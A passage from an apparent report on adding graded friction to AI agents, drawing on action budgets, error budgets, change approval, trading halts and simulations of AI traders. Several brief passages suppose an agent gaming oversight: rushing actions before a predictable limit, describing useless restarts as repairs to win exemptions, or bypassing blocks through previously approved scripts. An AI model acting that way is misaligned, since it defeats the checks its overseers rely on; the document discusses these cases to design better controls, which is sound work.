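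A budget limits the average loss but not the worst one. One deletion in a hundred would still lose 5,000 minutes, and the budget allows a deletion every day. Irreversible actions therefore need another safeguard, such as approval or a way to undo them. If the agent moved the backup to a folder that keeps files for 30 days, a mistake might lose only twenty minutes, and the action would use 0.2 points of the budget instead of 50.

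The number of points an action uses should depend on how much it affects, not on how many commands it takes. Otherwise, a command that deletes a thousand files uses as many points as one that deletes a single file, and an agent short of points has a reason to bundle its work into large commands. A company without good estimates of loss could start with the three categories in AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Under this guidance, agents can take low-risk, reversible actions alone, an operator is notified of medium-risk ones, and high-risk or irreversible ones require approval. The company could deduct points for medium-risk actions but not for low-risk ones.

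### Tiered circuit breakers for a whole population of agents

These limits cover one company's agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for a large network of agents with many owners. They worry that general intelligence could first emerge from many specialised agents working together, even if no single agent has it. They propose that such agents trade services in a controlled market, with gates between it and the outside world.

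Monitors would track volatility and other signs of trouble in this market, including a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. When a measure crossed its threshold, a circuit breaker would respond in tiers, from raising transaction costs or imposing rate limits on particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market to pausing all non-essential activity across the system. A halt would automatically trigger analysis of the anomaly, and full activity would resume once somebody had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

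The higher transaction costs resemble a tax on financial trades. An agent that can act at almost no cost can flood others with offers or requests, and a small fee on each interaction makes that expensive. The paper also suggests fees for particular kinds of harm. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for adding text to a shared database if 95% of it duplicated existing entries, because duplicates make everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that taxing interactions also has risks.

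They do not specify the thresholds, how to measure volatility, or how much each tier should raise costs. These choices largely determine whether the breakers would help. Suppose agents normally make 1,000 transactions a minute and a breaker trips at 3,000. A holiday sale could trip it, while a fault that spread slowly and raised the total to 1,200 would not.

The proposal also doesn't say which activity is essential. A restart during an outage could be the repair or another useless attempt. Resuming work after a pause is also difficult. Tomašev and colleagues call for safe procedures to restart interrupted work and for reliable tracking of tasks passed between agents, but leave the details open. One such detail is how full token buckets should be when work resumes. They would refill during the pause. If every agent came back with a full bucket, the pause would end in a burst of activity,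 so the buckets should start empty.

Tomašev and colleagues do not report testing the circuit breakers. They say their framework is meant for a future network, not today's agents, and that researchers would first need to build and evaluate several market designs in narrow, controllable settings. Stock exchanges have long used similar halts, but software companies offer a closer precedent for agents that maintain servers.

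### Error budgets and release freezes

Site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping online services running, has a rule that adds friction when a service becomes unreliable. Each service has a target, such as working 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, which allows 43.2 minutes of failure in 30 days. Developers can release new features until the budget runs out.

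Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, applies a version of this rule to an imaginary game service. The policy counts failed requests instead of minutes, so a service that receives a million requests in four weeks has an error budget of 1,000 failures. If the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and fixes for top-priority problems until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget also requires a written review. Thurgood stresses that the freeze gives the team permission to concentrate on reliability and is not a punishment. The freeze targets changes because they cause roughly 70% of Google's outages.

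That figure makes it plausible that a freeze prevents outages, but Thurgood doesn't compare services that use freezes with services that don't. Google Cloud (2018) points out that a freeze may also last unacceptably long, since an outage that uses the whole month's budget in one day would block releases for a month. It recommends at least slowing releases drastically so that engineers have time to fix the cause. It also suggests waiting until about 20% of the budget is available again (almost nine minutes of a 43.2-minute budget) before returning to normal, so that the next small failure doesn't immediately bring back the freeze.

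The rule can also take effect too late. In a worked example from Google Cloud, a service develops a fault that nobody can explain. The developers try some fixes, which reach users on day 16 but don't work. By then, undoing the fault would mean reversing two weeks of daily releases, which is impractical. Releases stop only when the budget runs out on day 20.

The speed at which a service uses its budget gives an earlier warning. If 2% of requests are failing and the target allows 0.1%, the service is using its budget at twenty times the sustainable rate, and a full month's budget will last 36 hours. The company could cut the server agent's refill rate as soon as it saw this.

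An error budget measures harm that has already happened, not how uncertain conditions are now. A stable service may face weeks of friction after one freak outage, while a service that has just moved to an unfamiliar database faces no added friction if its budget is full. An error budget is therefore a useful backstop for a system that scales friction with uncertainty, but it can't replace a detector of unfamiliar conditions.

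### Why slower approval can make changes riskier

After an outage, companies often require more people to approve changes. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, examined formal processes in which a senior manager or an outside committee must approve significant changes. Its *State of DevOps 2019* found no evidence that these processes were associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents whose organisations had them were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group for software delivery performance.

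DORA also found support for the explanation that slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger, less frequent batches, which are riskier. Suppose each change has an independent 2% chance of containing a fault. If a team releases twenty changes one at a time, each release has a 2% chance of failing, and a failure has only one likely cause. If the team waits for a monthly meeting and releases all twenty at once, the release has a 33% chance of failing. If it fails, the engineers have twenty changes to check, and reversing the release also removes the changes that worked.

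Twenty changes contain the same expected number of faults, 0.4, whether they are released together or separately. Batching makes each fault harder to find and undo, which prolongs outages. It also raises the share of releases that fail, so some of the link between slow approval and failed changes could come from counting failures per release.

Surveys like DORA's cannot establish causation. A bank with old, fragile software may require formal approval because its changes often fail, in which case the software explains both the approvals and the poor performance. If the companies with the most fragile systems adopted formal approval and it reduced their failures to the average level, the survey would show no link between approval and failures, even though approval had helped. DORA's conclusion that extra approvals make things worse is stronger than its evidence, although the batching mechanism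 is convincing.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, that automated tests catch faults early, and that teams identify high-risk changes for extra scrutiny. It also warns against treating all changes equally. This advice supports friction that depends on a change's risk, but not sending every change to a committee after a week of failures.

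AI has made the question more pressing by increasing the number of changes. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, says AI improves teams' output but often reduces stability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls AI an amplifier that magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of struggling ones.

DORA published a further report in 2026 on the financial return from AI. In DORA's model, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the report. Growth in the number of changes matters more than this rise in the failure rate. If a team goes from 100 changes a month to 200, its failed changes rise from five to twelve.

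The post also reports two much larger increases, of 242% in incidents per proposed code change and nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These can't easily both describe the same teams, because together they imply that the number of proposed changes fell by about half, while the post says that AI users complete more work. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much instability AI adds.

More recent data suggest that some of the trouble has moved from failed builds and tests to a backlog of unfinished work. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. The newsletter comes from CircleCI, which sells tools for such runs. The success rate on the main copies of teams' code had recovered from a five-year low, but most teams were not delivering faster. The backlog was growing because reviewing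 and combining changes had not become much easier. A stricter approval rule would increase it further.

A company can also respond by making mistakes easier to undo. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reworked its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back releases as the number of changes grew. This reduces the harm from a wrong action, so each change needs less friction under the threshold rule.

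### Amazon's "controlled friction"

Amazon took a more restrictive approach in March 2026, after its shopping site and app repeatedly failed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site.

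The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level Amazon engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. But Amazon told Fortune that it has no such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*), and said in its own statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that internal documents set out a broader measure, a temporary reset for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. NDTV reports that engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before releasing it. These reports may be compatible with Amazon's denial if the reset applied to every change on those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

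Amazon and the press also disagree about the causes. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's error affect more than it should have.

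If Amazon's account is right, a second reviewer might not have helped, because the reviewer could have trusted the same wiki. Limiting how much of the site one change could affect at a time would have reduced the harm even if no one spotted the mistake.

The reset is one of the clearest examples of a large company adding friction because its systems had become unstable. It was temporary and covered only critical systems, so it is narrower than the blanket approvals that DORA criticises. Amazon does not appear to have published any results, though the 90 days should have ended around June. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November the company revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use, but this is little evidence of whether the reset worked. Even a fall in outages would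 be hard to interpret, because a week with four serious incidents is unusual and the next few weeks would probably have had fewer anyway.

### When the limit blocks the repair

A limit that tightens during an outage can block the action that would end the outage. Suppose the server agent uses its five tokens on restarts, and all five fail because the database is down. One earlier repair had also failed, so six of its last twenty repairs have now failed and its tokens stop refilling. The agent then discovers the real fault and could switch to a standby database, but it has no tokens left. Because it can't attempt more repairs, the record of its last twenty never changes, and the limit stays until a person lifts it.

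Tying the agent's budget to the service's error rate instead of the agent's own failures can cause the same deadlock. The errors continue until somebody repairs the database, and the agent can't repair it until the errors fall. A minimum refill rate, such as one token every half hour, prevents a permanent deadlock, but half an hour is a long wait during an outage.

Release freezes deal with this through exemptions. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* allows urgent security fixes during a freeze, as well as fixes for the cause of the errors. An engineer can usually explain why a change qualifies. An agent could too, but it would also have described each of its useless restarts as a repair, so it should not be able to grant its own exemptions.

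The company could instead list a few recovery actions in advance, such as switching to the standby database, and reserve two tokens for them. If the agent chooses the wrong one, the reserve allows at most two extra mistakes. Actions on the list should be easy to undo, and the software that enforces the limit should check the command itself rather than the agent's description of it.

Engineers also need a way to lift the limit. Jarmak advises keeping the means of recovery outside the part of the system that a single failure can disable. If the program that controls the tokens stores its settings in the failed database, neither the agent nor the engineer can change them. An engineer who can't lift the limit will probably make the repair by hand from a personal account, which has no limit, and a tired person can do as much damage as the agent.

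Emergency routes can weaken a freeze too. If an ordinary change takes a week to approve and an emergency change takes ten minutes, engineers will label more changes as emergencies, and those changes will reach customers with fewer checks. DORA recommends making the ordinary process fast and reliable enough to use in an emergency. For the server agent, that means using the same gateway and automated checks in all conditions, and changing only how many actions it can take and how much of its budget each one uses when conditions get worse.

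## What trading halts show about friction triggered by volatility

Stock exchanges have added friction in volatile conditions since 1988, so they offer a longer record than software companies do. Computer programs place many of the orders, the rules are public, and exchanges record the time of every order to a fraction of a second. Researchers can therefore check what happened to prices before, during and after a halt. It is much harder to check the effects of pausing an agent that repairs servers.

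US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* traces the rule to Black Monday in October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost more than 20% in a day. The rule stopped trading only once before 2020, then four times in ten days at the start of the pandemic.

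Individual stocks have their own limits, which US regulators introduced after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within an hour. Under the current rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, a large company's shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Traders can still place and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange doesn't execute any trades.

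These rules add no friction until the price reaches a limit, and then they stop all trading. Margin, the deposit that traders must keep against possible losses, is closer to scaled friction because it can rise gradually with volatility.

### Time to find buyers

Supporters of halts argue that traders need time to read the news, check their positions and decide what a share is worth. A halt also gives buyers time to arrive. If a thousand people want to sell in the same minute and buyers need ten minutes to respond, the price may fall much further than the news justifies.

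*Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) describes how a pause on the Tokyo Stock Exchange affected Toyota's shares on 13 March 2020, during the pandemic sell-off. The shares had closed at 6,309 yen the day before, and the orders waiting at 9:00 would have produced an opening price of 5,850 yen. That was outside the permitted range, so the exchange delayed the opening and widened the range every three minutes. New buy orders arrived during the pause, and trading began at 9:09 at 5,926 yen, which reversed about a sixth of the fall implied by the 9:00 orders.

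Critics reply that a halt doesn't remove anyone's reason to sell. The economist Eugene Fama argued after the 1987 crash that halts only postpone volatility. If sellers are reacting to real bad news, the price has to fall anyway, and a halt leaves people holding shares they would rather have sold.

### The rush before a halt

A halt can also change what traders do before it begins. Suppose an investor plans to sell 1,000 shares over an afternoon, and the market is down 6%. If it falls another percentage point, trading will stop and the investor may be stuck with unsold shares. Selling all of them at once is safer, but if many investors do this, they push the market's loss to 7% and cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect.

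*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows in a theoretical model that traders who expect a halt bring their trades forward, which can make price movements larger. When the paper models a main market and a smaller one that halt together, some traders switch to the smaller market, so price movements shrink on the main market and grow on the smaller one. If the main exchange measured only its own prices, it would consider the halt a success even though part of the volatility had moved to the smaller market.

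*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the rush in more detail. Investors are less willing to hold shares that they may soon be unable to sell, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers. This pressure grows as the market nears the limit. In data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, volatility and trading rose as the market approached a limit, and volatility rose fastest closest to it. Bad news could cause part of this pattern, because it both lowers prices and makes investors less certain. In the model, a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall.

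China's experience in January 2016 fits the model well. Its exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. Regulators then suspended the rule after four trading days. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price discovery (the process by which trading reveals what shares are worth) and contributed to volatility. The halts therefore probably increased the harm, and at best delayed it.

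A limit of 5% was tight for such a volatile market. A 5% fall is extremely unusual in a market whose daily movements have a standard deviation of 1%, but if the standard deviation is 2.5%, a normal distribution would produce a fall that large on five or six trading days a year. Real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts. The second limit was only two percentage points below the first, so traders who had just been through one halt had good reason to sell before the next.

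Hui Chen told Vereckey that regulators should set limits relative to a market's normal volatility and look for direct signs that trading has broken down. He found "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the US market approached the 7% limit in March 2020, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the four halts. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so these halts are weak evidence either way.

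Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, propose starting a halt when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level. In their model, this reduces the magnet effect. This would support scaled friction, but they tested the proposal only in theory and describe it as a first step towards a better design.

### Pausing one part of a connected market

On 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply at the opening, and Limit Up-Limit Down caused 1,278 trading pauses, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate that more than 1,000 of them, about 85%, were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share.

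A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders profit from any gap. If a fund holds $100 of shares but sells for $90, a trader can buy the fund and sell the shares. This becomes risky when trading in some of the shares is paused, because the trader cannot sell them or be sure what they are worth, and impossible when trading in the fund itself is paused. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, said that some funds appeared to trade far below the value of their holdings that day.

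People who sold a fund at such a discount lost money even if the shares inside it soon recovered. The pauses and the late opening of many shares both contributed, and an SEC study found that trading rules and opening procedures had made the volatility worse. At least some of the harm therefore shifted from investors in the paused securities to investors in linked funds.

Pauses can also protect linked securities. Brugler and Linton found that suspending a share may not improve trading in that share, but it limits the spread of poor trading conditions to others in a falling market. They found the reverse in a rising market. Evaluating only the suspended share would miss both effects.

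The server agent's company could face the same problem. If it pauses repairs to the database but lets other agents keep working on services that depend on the database, those agents may act on stale data. If it pauses every agent, a fault in one service stops useful work on the others. The company has to know which services depend on each other before it decides which agents to pause.

### Do pauses calm trading afterwards?

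The two most careful studies disagree. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compared 195 pauses on Nasdaq between 2010 and 2014 with 1,755 price movements of more than 5% within five minutes, in the same shares, from the 17 months before the pause rules existed. Volatility was higher in the half hour before a pause than before a comparable movement, and about twice as high in the half hour after. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, which made trading more expensive.

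Hautsch and Horvath also found benefits. Orders placed during a pause gave useful information about where the price would settle, and some traders were more willing to bet against the price movement when they knew a pause would protect them. But their evidence suggests that a pause doesn't calm the market, and that the volatility it interrupts occurs before and after it instead.

Kasahara and Yamada found the opposite in Tokyo. They studied the 500 most valuable listings from 2014 to 2021, where about 9% of daily openings involved a pause. Big news causes both pauses and volatility, so they used a trading rule to separate the effects of pauses from those of news. Tokyo sets its limits in yen, so the percentage movement that starts a pause depends on the share's price. If the limit is 30 yen for every share priced between 1,000 and 1,500 yen, a share at 1,000 yen pauses after a 3% movement,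 while one at 1,450 yen pauses after about 2%. Shares with tighter percentage limits pause more often for reasons that have little to do with their news.

Using this difference, Kasahara and Yamada estimated that a pause reduced volatility by about 31% over the first half hour of trading. In a half-hour window that began 90 minutes later, volatility was still about 10% lower. If pauses had only postponed volatility by an hour or so, it should have been higher by then. Order records suggest that volatility fell because traders used the pause to place large orders against the initial movement. By the time trading started, about 14% of that movement had reversed.

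Pauses helped less in conditions close to a crisis: when prices were falling, when the whole market had moved sharply, and when a share had been very volatile the day before. Kasahara and Yamada suggest that buyers are more reluctant to step in under these conditions.

Several differences could explain the disagreement. The Nasdaq pauses followed large price moves during the day, often in smaller companies, and lasted exactly five minutes. The Tokyo pauses mostly followed price moves of 1.5% to 3% at the opening, in large companies, and ended as soon as enough opposing orders arrived. The Nasdaq study also compared different years, so other changes in the market could have affected its result. The Tokyo estimate is probably more reliable, but it applies to small shocks, which are less relevant to an outage.

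The length and purpose of a pause seem to matter as well. *Nasdaq Trading Halts* (Christie, Corwin and Harris, 2002) studied halts for company news. Volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level when trading reopened after five minutes of quotes, but the effect was much smaller when it reopened the next day after 90 minutes of quotes. The news may have differed between the two groups, but the result fits the idea that a halt works only if people can do something useful during it. For the server agent, that would mean someone diagnosing the fault while the agent waits.

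### Margin that rises with volatility

A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a contract and covers the loss if one of them cannot pay. It protects itself by collecting margin from both. When prices become more volatile, a trader who defaults could leave a larger loss, so the clearing house asks for more margin.

Suppose a trader holds futures contracts worth $1 million, and the required margin is 5%, or $50,000. If volatility doubles and the clearing house raises the margin to 10%, the trader must find another $50,000 or sell half of the contracts. If many traders sell, prices fall further, volatility rises, and the clearing house may raise the margin again.

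In March 2020, initial margin on centrally cleared contracts rose by roughly $300 billion. After examining this increase in their *Review of margining practices* (2022), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and two other international bodies called for further work on how strongly margin should respond to market stress and how well firms prepare for large demands. Higher margin reduces the harm from a default, but it can move part of the harm from the clearing house to the firms that have to pay, because they need cash when it is hardest to get. Firms that sell other assets to raise the cash pass the pressure on to other markets.

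A clearing house can soften this by requiring more in quiet times. If it had required 8% all along, the rise to 10% would have forced the trader to find $20,000 instead of $50,000. But the trader would have had another $30,000 tied up on every quiet day.

An action budget can cause a similar problem. If restarting a server suddenly uses ten points instead of one, an agent halfway through restarting a group of servers may run out of points and leave the service worse than it was before the repair. The company could avoid this by having the agent reserve enough points for the whole repair before starting, at the rate that applies then.

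### Simulated crashes with AI traders

Language models now trade with real money, and many of them read the same news. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested what could happen when hundreds of them trade the same share. They first gave three models descriptions of a market and asked each to buy, sell or hold. After an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time, almost always their entire holding. Without a headline, the models reacted differently to prices. Luna never traded, while DeepSeek V4 Flash usually sold after a 6% fall if it was already losing money.

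Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. The market contained 400 agents that followed one model's measured behaviour and held 300 shares each. Ordinary "value traders" also took part, buying whenever the price fell below $100 and selling whenever it rose above it. In one scenario, most of the agents received a fake headline. In another, an outside seller caused a crash about the size of the one in 2010.

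The table shows the average deepest fall with agents that behaved like DeepSeek.

| Rule | Fake headline | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no limits | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents with the US exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Agents with hard loss limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with a ten-minute freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The hard loss limits capped each agent's holding and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. In the outside crash, agents reached this loss limit before their selling could deepen the fall, so the limits removed all the harm that agents had added. The limits worked less well against the fake headline because agents sold before they had lost anything. About 6% of the fake-headline runs still ended in a fall of at least 5%.

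The outcome depended heavily on what an agent did when it reached its limit. Many investors use a stop-loss order, which sells their shares once the price drops to a set level. When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, the share lost more than half its value after 400 of 450 shocks. Each sale lowered the price and pushed other agents past their own limits. An automatic safeguard should therefore leave an agent doing nothing where that is safe, rather than make hundreds of agents take the same drastic action together.

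The freeze stopped agents from placing new orders for ten minutes when the price fell within one minute by more than three times the standard deviation of one-minute movements in a calm market. It took effect without needing a language model's output, which matters because a decision took about four minutes in a popular trading-agent framework that Wang and Saxena timed.

The exchange pause never started in 300 runs with the fake headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the price never stayed at the edge of the band long enough to trigger a pause. In the outside crash, the exchange paused trading about twice per run, which removed roughly half of the extra fall the agents caused. The freeze and the exchange pause both react to price movements, but how each one measures them made a large difference.

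The agents' own trades also triggered the freeze falsely in calm hours by moving the price. It stopped the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times per calm hour and agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash 2.4 times. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

These results come from a simple simulated market where value traders always know the right price and never panic. The agents also don't anticipate the freeze, so the simulation cannot produce a magnet effect. Real agents that knew the rule might sell earlier. Much of the danger came from the agents acting on the same four-minute cycle. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in 13% of runs instead of all of them.

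### Watching the agents instead of the price

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) explored the benefit of making agents act at different times. Kohli simulated AI agents that manage savings for many clients and measured how far the agents pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. One safeguard was a circuit breaker triggered by the agents' combined trading rather than by prices. It capped that trading when it exceeded a set share of the market's daily volume.

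| Safeguard | Reduction in worst falls caused by agents | Days on which the breaker acted |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker at 10% of volume, capped at 5% | 59% | 54% |
| Breaker at 20% of volume, capped at 10% | 35% | 15% |
| The 20% breaker, with trades spread over five days and varied risk rules | 63% | 0.7% |
| Clients spread evenly over ten model providers | none | – |

The combination did best and needed the breaker least. The usual friction came from spreading out trades and varying the rules that tell agents when to sell, so the agents rarely all sold together. Using more model providers didn't help because most selling came from automatic risk rules, which were similar across models.

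This is one researcher's simulation, and servers differ from stock markets. But it gives the server agent's company another reason to count restarts across all its agents and to vary their waiting times.

### Why volatility cannot identify the cause

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves that volatility can be identical in a market that traders are destabilising and one that they are steadying. In the simplest version of the model, each period's price change has two parts:

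price change = β × (direction of the last change) + news

The direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. When β is positive, traders follow the herd, buying after rises and selling after falls; when it is negative, they do the reverse and push the price back. The news is random and equally likely to be good or bad.

Rises and falls are equally common in both markets, so traders in each push the price up by the size of β half the time and down by the same amount the other half. The two markets therefore have the same distribution of single-period price changes, and so the same volatility and frequency of large losses. If the two groups of traders are the same size, the amount of trading is also the same. A limit based on these measures cannot treat the two markets differently.

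The order of the changes is very different, however. Suppose the news is normally distributed and β equals its standard deviation. In the herding market, a fall has an 84% chance of being followed by another fall, so a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average. In the other market, the chance is 16% and a run lasts 1.2 periods on average.

A regulator can therefore tell them apart by counting how often consecutive price changes have the same direction, or by comparing volatility over different lengths of time. With these numbers, the variance of price changes is the same in both markets over one period, but almost four times as large in the herding market over two. Aldridge's result rules out the usual measures of volatility, but not every measure that uses price movements.

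The better signal can be slow. According to Aldridge's formula, 27 observations are enough to identify strong herding with at most a 5% chance of error. If β is a tenth as large, the same guarantee takes about 2,700 observations, or roughly seven trading days of one-minute prices, and a flash crash would be over long before then. Aldridge proves that for any test, the number of observations needed rises with the square of the ratio of noise to β.

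In the same model, a large enough fee on every trade stops profit-seeking traders from joining the herd, but no uniform fee makes it profitable for them to trade against the herd. In Aldridge's model, the stabilising trades come from market makers, firms that earn a payment for taking the other side of people's trades. These firms can leave suddenly. In one example, they withdraw when the money following the herd reaches 0.51 units and return only after it drops below 0.21. Friction that drives away the participants who steady a system may therefore have effects that last after the friction is lifted.

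Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, also conclude that volatility alone is a poor trigger for regulation, but their evidence is much weaker. They trained three kinds of trading agent on the prices of three cryptocurrencies. The cautious agents had the most volatile returns but not the longest periods of large losses. However, the researchers trained each set-up only once and judged the results by looking at charts, and the agents' trades had no effect on prices. Two of the cautious agents learned not to trade. The study gives a reason to test the theorem on real markets but does little to confirm it.

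### When to add friction, and to whom

A freeze triggered by sudden price falls worked well in Wang and Saxena's simulation. This is compatible with Aldridge's proof that volatility cannot show which traders are harmful, because the designers of the freeze had already decided whom to stop. They froze only the AI agents, left the value traders free to buy, and used price falls only to time the freeze.

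Volatility can therefore be a reasonable signal that something is wrong, as long as the choice of which actions to restrict depends on another measure. The hard loss limits used each agent's own losses, and Kohli's breaker used the agents' combined trading. For the server agent, a jump in the number of slow servers could trigger friction, and whether that friction applies to restarts would depend on how often the agent's recent restarts had worked. Switching to the standby database is more like the value traders' buying, so it should stay available.

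The magnet effect is a reason to avoid sharp, predictable limits. Suppose the server agent knows that every restart will need approval once 5% of requests are failing. At 4.9%, it has a reason to restart everything it might later want to restart, particularly if its training rewarded it for finishing tasks quickly. The company can reduce this incentive by raising friction in small steps, and by always requiring approval for irreversible actions so that the agent gains nothing from taking them early. The company can also test for the effect by telling only some copies of the agent about the limit and comparing how the two groups act as the failure rate approaches it.

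Pausing trading does less harm than pausing work in most settings where agents operate. A company can keep making cars while trading in its shares is paused, but customers of a failed website get no service while its repair is on hold. A trading pause also attracts buyers looking for a low price. Outsiders have no similar incentive to fix a company's database, so the company has to provide its own help during the delay.

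Agents outside markets also lack a single number like a share price, which thousands of people update every second. A company that copies the exchanges' rules has to choose its own measure of trouble, which may be wrong or late. But a company controls its own agents and can see all their actions, so it can coordinate them in ways that an exchange cannot coordinate traders. Traders compete with each other and have good reason to get around a halt, perhaps by moving to another exchange.

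## How to test whether friction reduced harm or moved it

A company can easily count the actions that friction blocked, but that number is a poor measure of the harm prevented. A blocked restart might have been useless or the right repair. The agent may also have reached the same result another way, such as by running a script that somebody approved months earlier, and the log of blocked actions would not include that.

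Hospitals face the same problem with software that interrupts doctors when they order a risky prescription. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies of such alerts in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, but only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. One trial tested an alert that made it very hard to order the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% under the usual practice. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients, which a count of blocked orders would have missed. Bell and colleagues class these consequences as not detrimental, so the patients may have suffered no lasting harm.

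### Adding up the harm

To find out whether friction helped, a company has to add up the harm from five sources. The table shows this sum for the server agent over one month, in minutes of lost service. The figures are invented.

| Source of harm | Without friction | With friction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions the agent took alone | 400 | 100 |
| Delay to actions that later went ahead | 0 | 120 |
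| Reviewers' errors | 0 | 60 |
| Actions on routes without friction | 50 | 110 |
| Useful actions never taken | 20 | 70 |
| Total | 470 | 460 |

Harm from the agent's own mistakes fell by 300 minutes, but harm from the other sources rose by 290, so friction removed about 2% of the total harm. A company that looked only at the first row would conclude that friction had removed three-quarters of it.

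Each loss should appear in only one row. If an engineer approves a bad restart, the loss counts as a reviewer's error. If an engineer refuses a good one, it counts as a useful action never taken. The delay row should include only actions that worked. The company should also record the engineers' time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures how many times a person had to intervene in tasks the agent completed, and what share of tasks it completed with no more than a given number of interventions. If the agent finishes 80% of its tasks without help on ordinary days but only 30% during outages, the company knows how much extra work to expect.

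Reviewers' errors are hard to see in ordinary records because nobody knows which approvals were wrong until something breaks. Testers can plant mistakes to reveal these errors, as long as software intercepts the mistakes before they take effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long a person taking over from an agent needs to acknowledge the handover and gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says an evaluation should measure how well the system recovers, as well as whether the person spots the problem.

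Useful actions that were never taken are even harder to measure, because they leave no result to inspect. The company could run a random sample of the blocked actions on a copy of its system to see whether they would have worked. For actions that are easy to undo, it could also waive friction for a random one in twenty requests and compare their outcomes with those of the rest.

The company also has to look beyond its own logs. During the San Francisco blackout, a count of collisions involving Waymo's cars would have left out the ambulance and fire crews the cars delayed.

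### A measure from criminology

Criminologists have long asked a similar question about policing. If the police put more patrols on one street, burglars might give up or move to the next street. In *The geographical movement of a crime*, Bowers and Johnson (2003) describe the weighted displacement quotient, a measure they developed to test for such movement. It compares the change in crime in a target area with the change in a nearby area to which crime might move, and uses a third area to allow for changes that would have happened anyway.

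For agents, let A be the number of incidents on guarded actions, B the number on unguarded routes, and C the number in a comparison group whose friction did not change. A 0 marks the period before the company added friction and a 1 the period after. The formula, as Cahill (2011) sets it out in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, is then

quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

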